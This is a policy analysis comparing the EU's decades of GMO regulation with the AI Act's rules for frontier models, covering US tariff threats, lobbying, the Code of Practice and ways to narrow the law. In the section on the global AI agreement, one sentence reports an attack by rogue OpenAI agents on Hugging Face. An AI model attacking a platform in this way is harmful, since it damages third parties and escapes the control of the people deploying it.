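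In July, Washington imposed a first set of duties, of at least 10%, on about 60 trading partners, citing goods made with forced labour. TTNews' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* reported that two small businesses sued within a day, arguing that the administration was misusing Section 301 to bring back the earlier tariffs. In November, USTR proposed a second set of duties on 14 economies, including 15% on the EU, on the grounds that they produce more factory goods than markets can absorb. Companies can comment until 5 January 2027, and USTR will hold hearings on 25 January, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026).

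After the ruling, Trump could no longer carry out tariff threats as quickly. Under the emergency law, he had been able to announce a tariff the day after a fine and choose when it took effect. Section 301 requires an investigation first, and the one on factory output took more than eight months to reach a proposal. After the Google fine of July 2026, Trump promised a "substantial TARIFF" at the earliest possible moment and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed". Three days later, TrendForce found only his announcement and no formal opening of an investigation by USTR. USTR proposed new tariffs on the EU four months later, for reasons concerning manufacturing.

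Section 301 tariffs may also last longer. They rest on a specific finding under a law that gives USTR the power to impose them, and many of those Trump placed on China in his first term survived under Joe Biden. Trump also has faster options. According to TTNews, he could revive the dormant investigation into digital taxes, and the ruling did not affect separate national-security tariffs on goods such as cars and steel. The Commission therefore probably has some months to prepare for retaliation over an AI fine, but it cannot count on them.

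The Turnberry cap gives Europe some further protection. Financial News reports that the proposed 15% already includes the normal duty on each product, whereas EUalive's *U.S. proposes new Section 301 tariffs on EU and 13 other partners* says it would be added to that duty. The Financial News account fits better with an American official's assurance that the duties respect the existing deals. If Financial News is right, the new tariffs will already reach the cap, and any extra tariff to punish AI rules would break the deal. EUalive reports that the Parliament's safeguard clause would make the EU's side of the agreement lapse if Washington went above 15%.

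USTR's draft nevertheless lets it raise the tariff to as much as 20% if it judges talks with the EU and the EU's existing commitments "unsatisfactory". This wording is broad enough to cover a dispute over digital rules, and Washington could probably add AI to its complaints without starting a new investigation.

### What the EU could do in reply

The EU had no dedicated legal tool against economic pressure during the GMO dispute. It now has the anti-coercion instrument, a regulation that took effect in December 2023. The regulation applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. Trump's demand that the EU reverse a fine seems to fit this definition closely, because the definition includes threats.

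The Commission first examines the case for up to four months. EU governments then decide by qualified majority, within about two more months, whether coercion has taken place. After that the EU tries to negotiate. If talks fail, it can impose tariffs, restrict services and investment, exclude foreign companies from public contracts or limit the protection of their intellectual property. The measures other than tariffs matter because the United States sells Europe more services than it buys, and tariffs on American goods would miss companies such as Google and OpenAI.

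The voting rule makes the instrument harder to use, because the EU does nothing if the Council is divided. Countries that export many cars to the United States or rely most on the US military have reasons to vote against escalation, and a blocking minority of them could stop it.

The EU has so far preferred milder steps. In July 2025 it prepared ordinary counter-tariffs on 93 billion euros of American goods, then suspended them after the Turnberry deal. *US launches trade probe into EU over big tech fines* (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026) reports that a year later the EU accepted the forced-labour duties because they stayed under the 15% cap. After Trump's threat over Google, the Commission's spokesperson welcomed talks but insisted on the EU's regulatory "autonomy". In November the Commission rejected USTR's reasoning about factory output and said it would examine the findings. The anti-coercion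 instrument may still discourage American officials from going too far, but nobody yet knows whether EU governments would vote to use it to defend an AI law.

### From corn to cars and defence

Washington had little leverage over GM crops because only about $300 million a year of corn sales was at stake. The EU exported more than 500 billion euros of goods to the United States in 2024. Raising tariffs on all of them by one percentage point would add over 5 billion euros a year in duties if trade volume stayed the same, more than ten times the value of the lost corn sales.

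US tariffs imposed over European AI rules would hurt exporters that have no stake in those rules. A German carmaker gains nothing from Article 55 of the AI Act, so it might ask its government to press the Commission for leniency. Sanctions in the GMO dispute would also have hurt European exporters, but the threat was never large enough to make them lobby for GM maize.

Security now also gives Washington leverage over Europe. In 2003 Washington needed European support over Iraq, but European governments now need American support for Ukraine and their own defence, and they know that Washington can link that support to other disputes. In September 2024, as a candidate, Vance suggested that the United States might reconsider its support for NATO if Europe tried to regulate Elon Musk's social network. After the Turnberry meeting, Šefčovič said in defence of the deal that it concerned security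 and Ukraine as well as trade. Bradford reports that European policymakers feared losing American security guarantees if they did not leave technology companies alone.

However, such broad leverage is hard to direct at any one policy. Washington has used tariff threats against digital taxes, antitrust fines, drug prices and factory subsidies, and in October 2026 USTR also began examining the EU's carbon import tax. The EU cannot satisfy all of these demands, and a concession on AI would give it little protection if a tariff could follow over something else. Bradford argues that any bargain that gave up AI rules would remain subject to the administration's whims. She also expects EU leaders to lose support at home, where the digital laws are popular, if they surrender openly.

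American AI companies are also less united than the corn growers, who all wanted the European market to open. Meta asked the Trump administration for help against EU rules, while several of its main competitors signed the Code of Practice. A provider that already runs the required evaluations may not want Washington to start a trade war to exempt a competitor from them.

Supporters of the frontier AI rules worry more about the Commission's own position. When American negotiators asked for faster GM approvals, the Commission could point to the national governments that were blocking them. It cannot do that over AI, because the Commission itself decides whether to open a case against OpenAI. It also negotiates over tariffs, and American negotiators know that it can grant what they want. If it made such a concession by leaving an investigation open, outsiders might not be able to tell.

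The DMA is the best available evidence against expecting this. The Commission also enforces that law alone, and it has fined American companies despite repeated threats. *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington has explicitly tied further tariff relief to the DMA and the DSA. In April 2026 Greer said the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". Three months later the Commission announced the Google fine, and he complained that a real dialogue needed a ceasefire. If the Commission agreed to a ceasefire, it would probably stop opening new DMA cases first, so a pause in new cases would be an early warning for the AI rules.

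### After the November 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. In *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (2026), Echikson and Bologa see potential new partners for the EU on technology regulation. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global AI rules, though it would take time.

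The new majority takes office in January 2027 and can hold hearings, question Greer and publicly encourage the Commission. It cannot easily take away Greer's tariff powers, because Congress gave them to USTR by law and Trump could veto a repeal. EUalive notes that Trump continued with tariffs despite the election result, and USTR published its proposal for the EU three weeks after the vote.

The GMO dispute also gives reason to doubt that a change of party in Washington would end trade pressure. The Bush administration brought the WTO case, the Obama administration negotiated TTIP, and officials under Biden were still complaining about biotech approvals. Both parties represent states that grow corn, and both have technology companies to defend. Some Democrats who want strict AI rules at home may also dislike seeing a foreign regulator fine American firms. A victory for these Democrats would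 make a tariff aimed at AI safety rules harder to justify to American voters, but a dispute over market power or digital taxes could continue much as before.

Brussels has renewed its campaign for a global AI agreement. Uuk reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argues that AI incidents often cross borders, and cites an attack by rogue OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that most speakers in an October parliamentary debate supported international cooperation, including with China, but disagreed about regulation inside Europe.

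Trump remains the main obstacle. About two weeks after the midterms, Euronews reported that he had rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for safety cooperation (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A week earlier, it reported that his US-led AI alliance had met resistance in Europe (*Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026).

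A global agreement could protect the frontier AI rules if it required similar evaluations and incident reports from every leading developer. American companies could then no longer complain that Europe alone burdened them, and USTR would struggle to call the requirements unreasonable. A weak agreement might weaken the rules, because Washington could ask the EU to accept it in place of Article 55. An agreement without the United States would offer little protection against American tariffs, just as the Cartagena Protocol did not help the EU in the GMO case.

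## Industry lobbying and the narrowing of the law

Seed companies, as well as governments, pressed the EU over GM crops. The companies lobbied and advertised in Europe from the late 1990s, but for more than twenty years they could not weaken the laws on approval and labelling. They got much of what they wanted in June 2026, when the EU instead exempted many gene-edited plants from most of the GMO rules. AI companies have also been more successful at shaping what the AI Act covers than at stopping it.

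### The campaigns that failed

In 1997 EuropaBio, the European biotech trade association, hired the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller. The firm drew up a campaign costing several million pounds and advised the industry to target sympathetic journalists, according to Farmers Weekly's *£millions for biotech PR effort* (1997). Its leaked written advice urged companies not to argue about health and the environment, because Europeans who saw a profit motive would not believe them. The firm recommended that regulators and politicians defend the safety of GM food instead, according to The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe*.

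This plan depended on people trusting regulators, and after mad cow disease many Britons did not. Greenberg Research, an American polling firm working for Monsanto, found in focus groups that support for the company's products fell once people heard that British food safety agencies had approved the seed, as edie's *Leaked memo shows "collapse of public support" for GM crops* reported.

In the summer of 1998, Monsanto spent £1 million on advertisements making its case to better-off readers of the British press. The campaign began as the Daily Telegraph published an article by Prince Charles attacking GM food. In Greenberg's polls, which BioWorld reported after they leaked, the share of Britons who considered GM food unacceptable rose from 38% in October 1997 to 51% in September 1998. Opinion was already worsening before the advertisements appeared, so the polls don't show whether the campaign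 did any harm, but it clearly did not stop the decline. Britain's advertising regulator upheld some of the 14 complaints it received. For example, Monsanto had claimed 20 years of safety testing but supplied evidence for only 16, according to a company statement published by IATP, an American farm policy institute.

In March 1999 Monsanto's president, Hendrik Verfaillie, admitted that the company's campaign to promote GM had backfired, according to Farmers Weekly's *Monsanto admits GM promotion failed* (1999). Two years later the industry announced another campaign, costing €5 million, in EuropaBio's *Biotech giants launch €5m GM publicity blitz* (2001), but the halt in approvals lasted another three years.

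Greenberg had also interviewed managers at six British food retailers in September 1998. They resented Monsanto for introducing GM food without preparing customers, which left the shops to win them over. They were open to a moratorium and hoped someone else, preferably the government, would act first. Within months the big chains were removing GM ingredients themselves. Bernauer and Meins argue in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (2003) that this kind of split among producers was one of the main reasons EU rules became strict. In the United States, seed companies, farmers and food manufacturers stayed united, and campaigners had little influence.

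Companies did better with politicians than with the public. While British opinion was turning against GM food, Greenberg found growing support for it among members of parliament and civil servants. In the same year, the European Parliament passed a directive that let companies patent genetic material. Monbiot (1998), in *Counter Spun*, a newspaper column hostile to the industry, called the lobbying campaign for it the biggest the Parliament had ever seen. Few shoppers followed patent law, so the Parliament could help the industry at little political risk.

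### The court ruling of 2018

Twenty years later, a legal victory for the industry's opponents started the process that narrowed the GMO laws. The Confédération Paysanne, the French farmers' union that had joined the early campaign against GM crops, went to court with other groups over plants bred with newer mutation methods. Directive 2001/18 exempts plants produced by mutation breeding, and the court had to decide whether that exemption also covered the newer methods.

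In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption from the EU's GMO law applied only to methods with a long safety record, so a plant altered with CRISPR needed the same approval as any other GMO. The judges reasoned that the new methods might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes, and that exempting them would defeat the law's protective purpose.

The ruling was hard to enforce. *Update on gene editing in agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026), a review that favours the technology, reports that 92% of recorded edits are small changes at a chosen point in the plant's DNA, which laboratories generally cannot tell from natural mutations. An importer could therefore bring in gene-edited grain without any test revealing it. The ruling was also expensive for breeders. Developing a GM crop for the EU market often costs several tens of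 millions of euros, which only large multinationals can afford.

In November 2019 EU governments asked the Commission for a study, and for a legislative proposal if the results justified one. The Commission published the study in April 2021 and its proposal in July 2023, according to the European Commission's history of the law. The Council and the Parliament reached a provisional deal on 4 December 2025.

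### What the 2026 law exempts

Regulation 2026/1388 covers plants made by changing existing genes at chosen points or by adding genes from the same species or a species they can be crossed with. It sorts these plants into two categories.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Limited changes that could also arise through conventional breeding | More extensive or complex changes |
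| Before sale | Authorities verify the category, with no risk assessment or authorisation | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labels | On seed and other planting material only | On products throughout the food chain |
| National bans on growing | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Use in organic farming | Banned | Banned |

The law defines "limited" partly by the number of changes. *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg* (Meunier, 2026), a critical account, gives the maximum as 40 for soya, 80 for maize, oilseed rape and potatoes, and 120 for wheat. Category 1 plants also may not contain foreign genes. Meunier points out that lawmakers did not change the definition of a GMO, so category 1 plants are still legally GMOs, but most GMO rules no longer apply to them.

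Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the edit. The Parliament asked for this exclusion, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. These two traits dominated the GM crops that Americans tried to sell to Europe in the 1990s. Maize 1507 has both traits and also contains foreign genes, so the new law does not loosen the rules for it.

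The law also loosens the rules for category 2. Authorities can tailor the risk assessment to the plant and waive post-market environmental monitoring, and an authorisation becomes permanent after its first renewal, according to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026).

The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old rules. The Commission still has to adopt a delegated act specifying what evidence a breeder must provide to prove that a plant belongs in category 1. It plans to do so in early 2028, so companies and campaigners can still influence how wide the exemption will be.

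### Supporters and critics

The law narrowly passed the Council on 21 April 2026. Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs NTGs* reports that 18 governments representing 66.59% of the EU's population voted for it, above the required 65%. Six governments opposed it and three, including Germany, abstained. If one more country the size of Sweden or Portugal had abstained, the law would have failed.

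Critics in the Parliament tried to restore what members had demanded in 2024, including labels on food and a ban on patents for these plants. An amendment at this stage needed 361 votes from the 720 members. One amendment to the article on verifying category 1 plants received 269 votes, with 357 against, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Most Socialists, Greens and members of the Left supported it. The centre-right and liberal groups voted heavily against it, as did most members of the two larger groups to their right.

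Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reported that thirty organisations from across the food industry, including Euroseeds, FoodDrinkEurope and the farmers' association Copa-Cogeca, welcomed the result. They argued that new varieties would help farmers cope with drought, pests and disease.

Critics object mainly to the lack of risk assessment and food labels, and to the patents. Austria argued that exempting category 1 plants from all risk assessment contradicts the precautionary principle and the Cartagena Protocol, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*. Friends of the Earth Europe complained that nobody would be liable if the plants caused harm, though it expected few of them to reach the market in the next few years. Organic farmers kept their own ban on gene-edited plants but fear the plants will spread into their fields.

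Patents worry even some supporters of gene editing. A small breeder who no longer needs a costly GMO approval might still have to pay a large company to use a patented plant. Lawmakers agreed on a voluntary code of conduct, a duty to declare patents, a group of experts and an impact study instead of a ban on such patents. *NGT Vote* (2026), a statement from the Austrian seed conservation group ARCHE NOAH, calls this a failure to limit corporate control over genetic resources.

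### How much was lobbying?

CRISPR created both the demand for reform and the best argument for it. Without a tool that made cheap, precise and untraceable changes, the Commission would have had little reason to reopen laws it had defended against the United States for two decades. There was also a strong argument for treating gene-edited crops like those from older mutation breeding.

But leaving labels off food in shops was a political choice that the science did not require. EU law already requires labels on food from GM crops even when no test can detect the modification, and relies on companies' records instead. The new law puts labels on seed bags and lists every category 1 variety in a public database, so lawmakers could have extended that record-keeping to food. More than 350 food companies from 16 countries asked them to keep the labels, according to GMWatch. The seed industry had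 good reason to want them dropped after its experience in the 1990s.

Lobbying probably had its greatest effect on terms such as these. In 2021, two years before the proposal, Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, described an industry campaign to exempt gene-edited plants, according to GMWatch's *Bill Gates finances lobby for « new GMOs » in Europe* (2021). Copa-Cogeca had called for limits on patents, but in June 2026 it campaigned against the amendments because they might delay the law, according to AZERTAC's *New rules for biotech crops clear final hurdle in European Parliament* (2026). The German farmers' association still supported several of them. The seed companies thus kept their patents partly because most organised farmers wanted the new plants more than they feared the patents.

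Farmers and breeders made the biggest political difference. In the 1990s retailers and food manufacturers abandoned the seed companies, but in 2026 most of the organised food industry supported them. Public concern about GM food had also faded, so politicians risked less by agreeing.

There is little sign that American pressure mattered. Washington wanted faster approval for the GM crops American farmers already grew, and the new law excludes those crops' main traits. Neither the EU's 2019 request for a study nor its 2025 trade statement with the United States was a concession on gene editing. But foreign competition may have had some influence. By 2026 five countries, including the United States, China and Japan, had approved gene-edited crops for sale, and European farmers' groups argued that they were falling behind.

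### Early lobbying on the AI Act

AI companies lobbied over definitions from the beginning. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents TIME published in 2023. The final Act likewise does not treat a general-purpose model as high-risk by default. The strict requirements for high-risk systems apply when someone builds the model into a product for a sensitive use.

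The largest attempt to keep models out of the law came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead of binding duties. France had a leading AI start-up to protect in Mistral AI, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The attempt failed, but the compromise lets companies use codes to show that they comply with the binding duties.

*The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) finds that technology companies and member states repeatedly won exceptions during negotiations on the Act. Its main example is the exclusion of national security uses, which a coalition of governments led by France obtained. Those governments wanted the exclusion for their own police and security services, so company lobbying explains only some of the exceptions.

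### Who shaped the Code of Practice, and who signed it

Once the Act had passed, companies turned to the Code of Practice. Its drafters produced several versions between November 2024 and July 2025, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Model providers also had their own workshops with the drafters, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, criticized as privileged access. The drafters needed to hear from the providers, who would have to carry out the measures, but the providers could also use these meetings to press for lighter duties.

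Some changes to the drafts of the Code favoured the companies. Early versions listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for providers to consider. Members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the Code was making the protection of fundamental rights voluntary.

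The final Code requires providers to assess four specific risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks, but the Code does not name them as mandatory. Most of the four already appeared in the leading American companies' own safety policies, which probably made the safety chapter easier to sign. The Code also eases some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one its provider has already assessed. For example, the provider may not need outside evaluators. This resembles the test for category 1 plants, which lets breeders avoid a risk assessment by showing that a new plant is equivalent to familiar ones.

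About two dozen companies had signed when the duties began to apply in August 2025.

| Company | Position in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed the whole Code |
| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter |
| Meta | Refused to sign |
| Leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba | Not on the list of signatories |

Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the safety chapter but objected to the copyright rules as overreach. For many companies, therefore, the most valuable concession would have been on training data rather than the frontier AI rules. A company that has signed also has a reason to want its competitors held to the same duties. None of Monsanto's competitors had such a reason, because every seed company wanted faster approvals.

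### The calls for a pause and the digital omnibus

On 3 July 2025, a month before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission for a two-year pause on both those duties and the Act's later rules on high-risk systems. The companies included Airbus, the chip machine maker ASML and Mistral. The Commission refused within days, and the model duties started on time. Mistral signed the Code a few weeks later.

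The request to delay the high-risk rules was more successful. Many European manufacturers, banks and hospitals would have had to comply with them, and the technical standards they needed to do so were late. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause on these rules. His 2024 report had made competitiveness a priority in Brussels. The Commission proposed a pause that November, in the digital omnibus. In June 2026 the Parliament approved the result by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

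The new start date is December 2027 for areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery. The omnibus also expanded the Act by banning "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. It gave companies only three extra months, not six, to start marking AI-generated content, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

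Providers of general-purpose models kept their safety duties, and the computing threshold stayed the same. The most important related change expanded the AI Office's powers. The office now also supervises AI systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model. National authorities keep responsibility in some areas, including law enforcement and banking. 1848's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* reports that the AI Office also gained powers over AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

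Industry won a delay to the rules that burdened European companies most, while the rules for the largest American models survived. European companies that build products on those models have some reason to defend those rules, because a provider that documents and tests its model saves them work. The GMO laws offered European food companies no comparable benefit. But the next round of lobbying may target the model rules directly, and companies would not need another omnibus to weaken them.

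### Ways to narrow the frontier AI rules without repeal

| Route | Who decides | Fixed date |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the 10^25 threshold | Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | None; the power comes up for renewal in August 2029 |
| Exempt an individual model | Commission | None; on the provider's request |
| Rewrite the guidelines on providers | Commission | None |
| Revise the Code of Practice | Drafters, with the Commission judging the result | None |
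| Replace the Code with a European standard | Standards bodies and the Commission | None |
| Amend the Act after a scheduled review | Commission proposes, Parliament and Council decide | Reports due in August 2028 and August 2029 |

#### The threshold

Raising the threshold would have the largest immediate effect. By Epoch AI's 2025 count, a limit of 10^26 would have exempted all but one of the models then in scope. The Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, so companies can present an increase as a technical update. A defensible change would also add other criteria, such as results on tests of dangerous capabilities, so that the rules still cover the most capable models.

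When a provider notifies the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold, it can also seek an exemption by arguing that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. A lenient Commission could exempt many models this way without changing the threshold.

#### The guidelines on providers

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain who counts as the provider of a model, which matters most when one company modifies another's. As a rule of thumb, the modifying company becomes a provider with its own duties if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

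If a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and releases it openly, a second company becomes a provider under this test only if it adds more than a third of that amount, or 2 × 10^25. It could add 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold itself, without becoming a provider, even though the extra training could give the model dangerous new abilities. The more computation used to train the original model, the more a modifier can add before the duties apply.

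The guidelines also explain which computing counts towards a model's total, including the generation of synthetic training data. If the Commission excluded some of it, models near the threshold would drop out of scope. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they describe how the Commission intends to apply the law. Changing them is the least visible way to narrow the law, and the Commission can do it without a vote in the Parliament or the Council.

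#### The Code and the standards

Under the Act, the AI Office is to encourage revisions of the Code as needed. Signatories could press for fewer outside evaluations, a broader definition of "similarly safe" models or a shorter list of mandatory risks. The omnibus also ended the vote by a committee of member states on giving a code formal validity, so governments have fewer opportunities to object to a weaker Code.

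A European standard could eventually replace the Code. Under Article 55, providers may rely on a code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Companies supply many of the experts who write such standards. Csernatoni cites a Corporate Europe Observatory analysis that concluded a few large technology companies were dictating guidelines on how AI systems should respect fundamental rights. Campaigners and academics seldom have the staff for years of committee work, so they could have less influence over a standard than they had over the Code.

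#### The scheduled reviews

Articles 97 and 112 of the original Act set the dates by which the Commission has to report on the law:

- **2 August 2028:** reports on the AI Office's powers and on whether supervision works, among other subjects;
- **about November 2028:** a report on the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, nine months before that power comes up for renewal;
- **2 August 2029:** a full evaluation of the Act, with a proposal to amend it where appropriate.

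Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance with the model duties. Companies with old models on the market have a reason to ask for a further delay before then. The Commission has also been running a "digital fitness check", a broad review of EU technology laws launched with the omnibus in November 2025, and could use the results to propose changes well before 2028.

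The full evaluation is due about two months after the European elections of June 2029, and the current Commission's term ends later that year. Unless this Commission proposes changes earlier, the next one will probably decide whether to propose amending Article 55. If it does, the Parliament and the Council are unlikely to agree on a new text before the end of 2030, since the gene-editing rules took almost three years to go from proposal to law.

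## Dependence on imported feed and imported AI models

Gene-edited plants won looser rules in 2026 partly because European farmers and food companies wanted them. Livestock farmers had wanted foreign soybeans for much longer. The EU had approved the main American GM soybean in 1996, so shipments continued even during the moratorium. This suggests that the EU held firm unless it needed the foreign product, a hypothesis that fits soybeans well but some smaller crops less well. If it is right, Europe's reliance on American AI models could threaten the frontier AI rules even without any lobbying.

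### Soybeans for feed, but no seeds for farmers

European farmers feed pigs and poultry on soymeal, the meal left after crushing soybeans for oil. From 2012 to 2014 the EU imported an average of 36.1 million tonnes of soybeans a year, counting meal as the beans it came from, according to the European Commission's *Genetically modified commodities in the EU* (2016). The EU's own harvest covered 3% of its needs. About 85% of the imports were probably genetically modified, a rough estimate based on the share of GM soy in the exporting countries' fields, because customs data do not separate GM from conventional beans.

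Imports have grown since, although the earlier average still included Britain. eFeedLink (2025) reported that the EU bought 14.5 million tonnes of soybeans and 20.1 million tonnes of meal between July 2024 and June 2025. Together these are equivalent to about 40 million tonnes of beans, at the Commission's conversion rate of 0.79 tonnes of meal per tonne of beans.

Most of the EU's feed protein comes from European grass and cereals, and net imports cover about 15% of the total. But the EU imports 94% of its soya protein and 74% of the protein in its oilseeds and protein crops for feed, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan for resilience, strategic autonomy and sustainability of the EU protein system* (2026). Farmers abroad use about 13 million hectares to grow soya for the EU. The plan calls replacing high-protein feed with what Europe already grows "very challenging", largely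 because of the land it would take.

EU approvals reflect this need. In April 2015 the EU allowed 58 GMOs in food and feed but only one, MON810 maize, to be grown commercially, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on EU's policies on GMOs* (2015). *Current approvals of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in the EU* (2026), by the testing laboratory Eurofins, lists five new approvals and eight renewals between December 2025 and September 2026 for single GM plants, including soybeans, maize, rapeseed, cotton and sugar beet. The list leaves out "stacks", plants that breeders make by crossing GM varieties, which need their own EU approval.

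Import approvals are nevertheless slow. They take four years on average from application to decision, compared with the one or two years that most countries take to approve a GM crop for growing, according to *Challenges and opportunities in the regulatory landscape of genetically modified crops* (Garcia-Alonso, Alcalde and colleagues, 2025). Most of these authors work for seed companies or their trade association.

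GM farming in Europe has shrunk. In 2013 farmers in five member states grew almost 150,000 hectares of MON810, a GM maize. By 2025 only Spain and Portugal still grew it, with almost 70,000 hectares in Spain, about 95% of the total (Guerrero 2025, *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture). Spanish farmers plant it mainly in the Ebro valley, where the corn borer is a constant problem. Guerrero calls the variety obsolete.

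Imports and cultivation went through similar votes, and governments regularly failed to reach a majority on either. The Commission then approved the imports but left maize 1507 undecided. The need for feed is one plausible reason for the difference. Another is that a GM seed can affect wildlife and neighbouring farms in Europe, whereas imported soymeal is fed to animals. A third is that shoppers see no label when an animal has eaten GM feed.

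In spring 2015, after the EU had allowed governments to ban the growing of approved GM crops, the Commission proposed letting them ban GM food and feed too. The Parliament rejected this later that year by 619 votes to 58, according to the European Parliament's record of the vote (2015). Giovanni La Via, the Italian chair of its environment committee, warned that the proposal could harm a farm sector "heavily dependent on protein supplies from GMO sources", as reported in *EU lawmakers throw out GMO compromise law* (2015). He also objected that national bans would break up the single market and that the EU had no internal border controls to enforce them. Some opponents of GM crops probably voted no because they thought the proposal unworkable. Even so, members who had accepted bans on growing GM crops that year refused to accept bans on GM feed.

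### Traces of unapproved crops

Exporting countries often approve a GM variety before the EU does, which the European Commission calls "asynchronous authorisation". Under its zero-tolerance policy, the EU could refuse a whole shipload because it contained a few kernels of the new variety.

In June 2011 the EU began allowing traces of unapproved GM material in imported animal feed, up to a "technical zero" of 0.1%. The European Commission describes this as the lowest level at which official laboratories get consistent results. The allowance covers a GMO only if a country outside the EU has approved it and an EU application has been pending for more than three months, or if an earlier EU approval has expired. Reuters reported in *EU allows unapproved GM material in feed imports* (2011) that the Commission wanted legal certainty for feed importers and secure supplies, but the change did not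 cover food.

The EU's new tolerance level for unapproved GMOs in feed was a small concession. *EU accepts new GMOs tolerance level in feed* (eFeedLink, 2011) cites a grain industry source who said it would help only when a ship still held dust or tiny remnants of an earlier cargo. Exporters still had to keep unapproved varieties almost entirely out of their shipments. The EU mainly solved the feed problem by approving more GMOs for import.

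Food crops got no such relief. On 31 July 2006 Bayer CropScience reported traces of its GM rice LL601 in American long-grain rice from the 2005 harvest. Neither the EU nor the United States had approved LL601 (emergency decision, EUR-Lex). On 23 August the Commission began requiring a laboratory certificate with every shipment (Times Higher Education, *Commission requires certification of US rice exports to stop unauthorised GMO entering*, 2006). Inspectors then found LL601 in certified shipments. After failing to agree on a testing method with Washington, the EU added its own tests that October (Times Higher Education, *Standing Committee backs Commission's decision on strict counter testing of US rice*). It lifted the measures only after the American industry found no LL601 in the 2009 crop (ISAAA, *European Commission Lifts Emergency Measures on US Long-Grain Rice*).

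The Canadian case lasted much longer. Researchers at the University of Saskatchewan developed Triffid, a GM flax that tolerates weedkiller left in the soil. Canada approved it in the 1990s, but European importers threatened to stop buying Canadian flax if farmers grew it commercially. The industry had most of the existing seed crushed, and Canada deregistered the variety in 2001. Ryan and Smyth (2012) describe this as the first withdrawal of a GM crop in Canada.

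Triffid reappeared in September 2009, when a German company found it in its bakery and cereal products. According to Fontanelli's *Unspoken SPS-plus and SPS-minus aspirations* (2021), the EU shut out Canadian flax for four months, until the two sides agreed on a testing scheme. The scheme required one test for every 5,000 bushels and ruled out any sample with 0.01% Triffid or more, a tenth of the limit the EU later allowed in feed. Ryan and Smyth found that Canadian flax exports to Europe were down 51% from the crop year before the discovery. By September 2011, laboratories had found Triffid in about 5% of nearly 11,000 seed lots. The testing requirement ended only on 1 May 2026, according to the Canadian Grain Commission's *Protocols for Canadian flaxseed shipments*.

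Rice fits the hypothesis, since Italy and Spain grow it and Asian exporters could replace American suppliers. Flax is a poor fit, because Canada was the world's leading producer and sent Europe more than 70% of its crop. A University of Saskatchewan thesis, *The European Union policy of zero tolerance*, put the extra cost to the Canadian industry at $7.5 million in 2009/10. It found that the policy cost the EU more, but the EU kept the policy.

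Dependence alone was not enough to make the EU give way. Livestock farmers and feed traders formed a large lobby in every member state, and their customers could not see the GM ingredient. But few companies crushed flax or baked with it, and shoppers ate it directly.

### When one version serves every market

Law professor Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of EU standards the "Brussels effect". Companies must meet EU rules to sell in Europe. If making a separate European version costs more than following those rules everywhere, they follow them everywhere, even where no law requires it. Other governments may then copy the EU law, partly because their own companies already comply.

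*Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) explains that the theory requires more than a large market and a capable regulator that sets strict standards. Producers must also find it hard to divert their business away from Europe, which Bradford calls inelasticity, and hard or expensive to separate their European supply from the rest, which she calls non-divisibility. The EU's privacy law is the standard example. Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global business, and it influenced later laws in California and Brazil.

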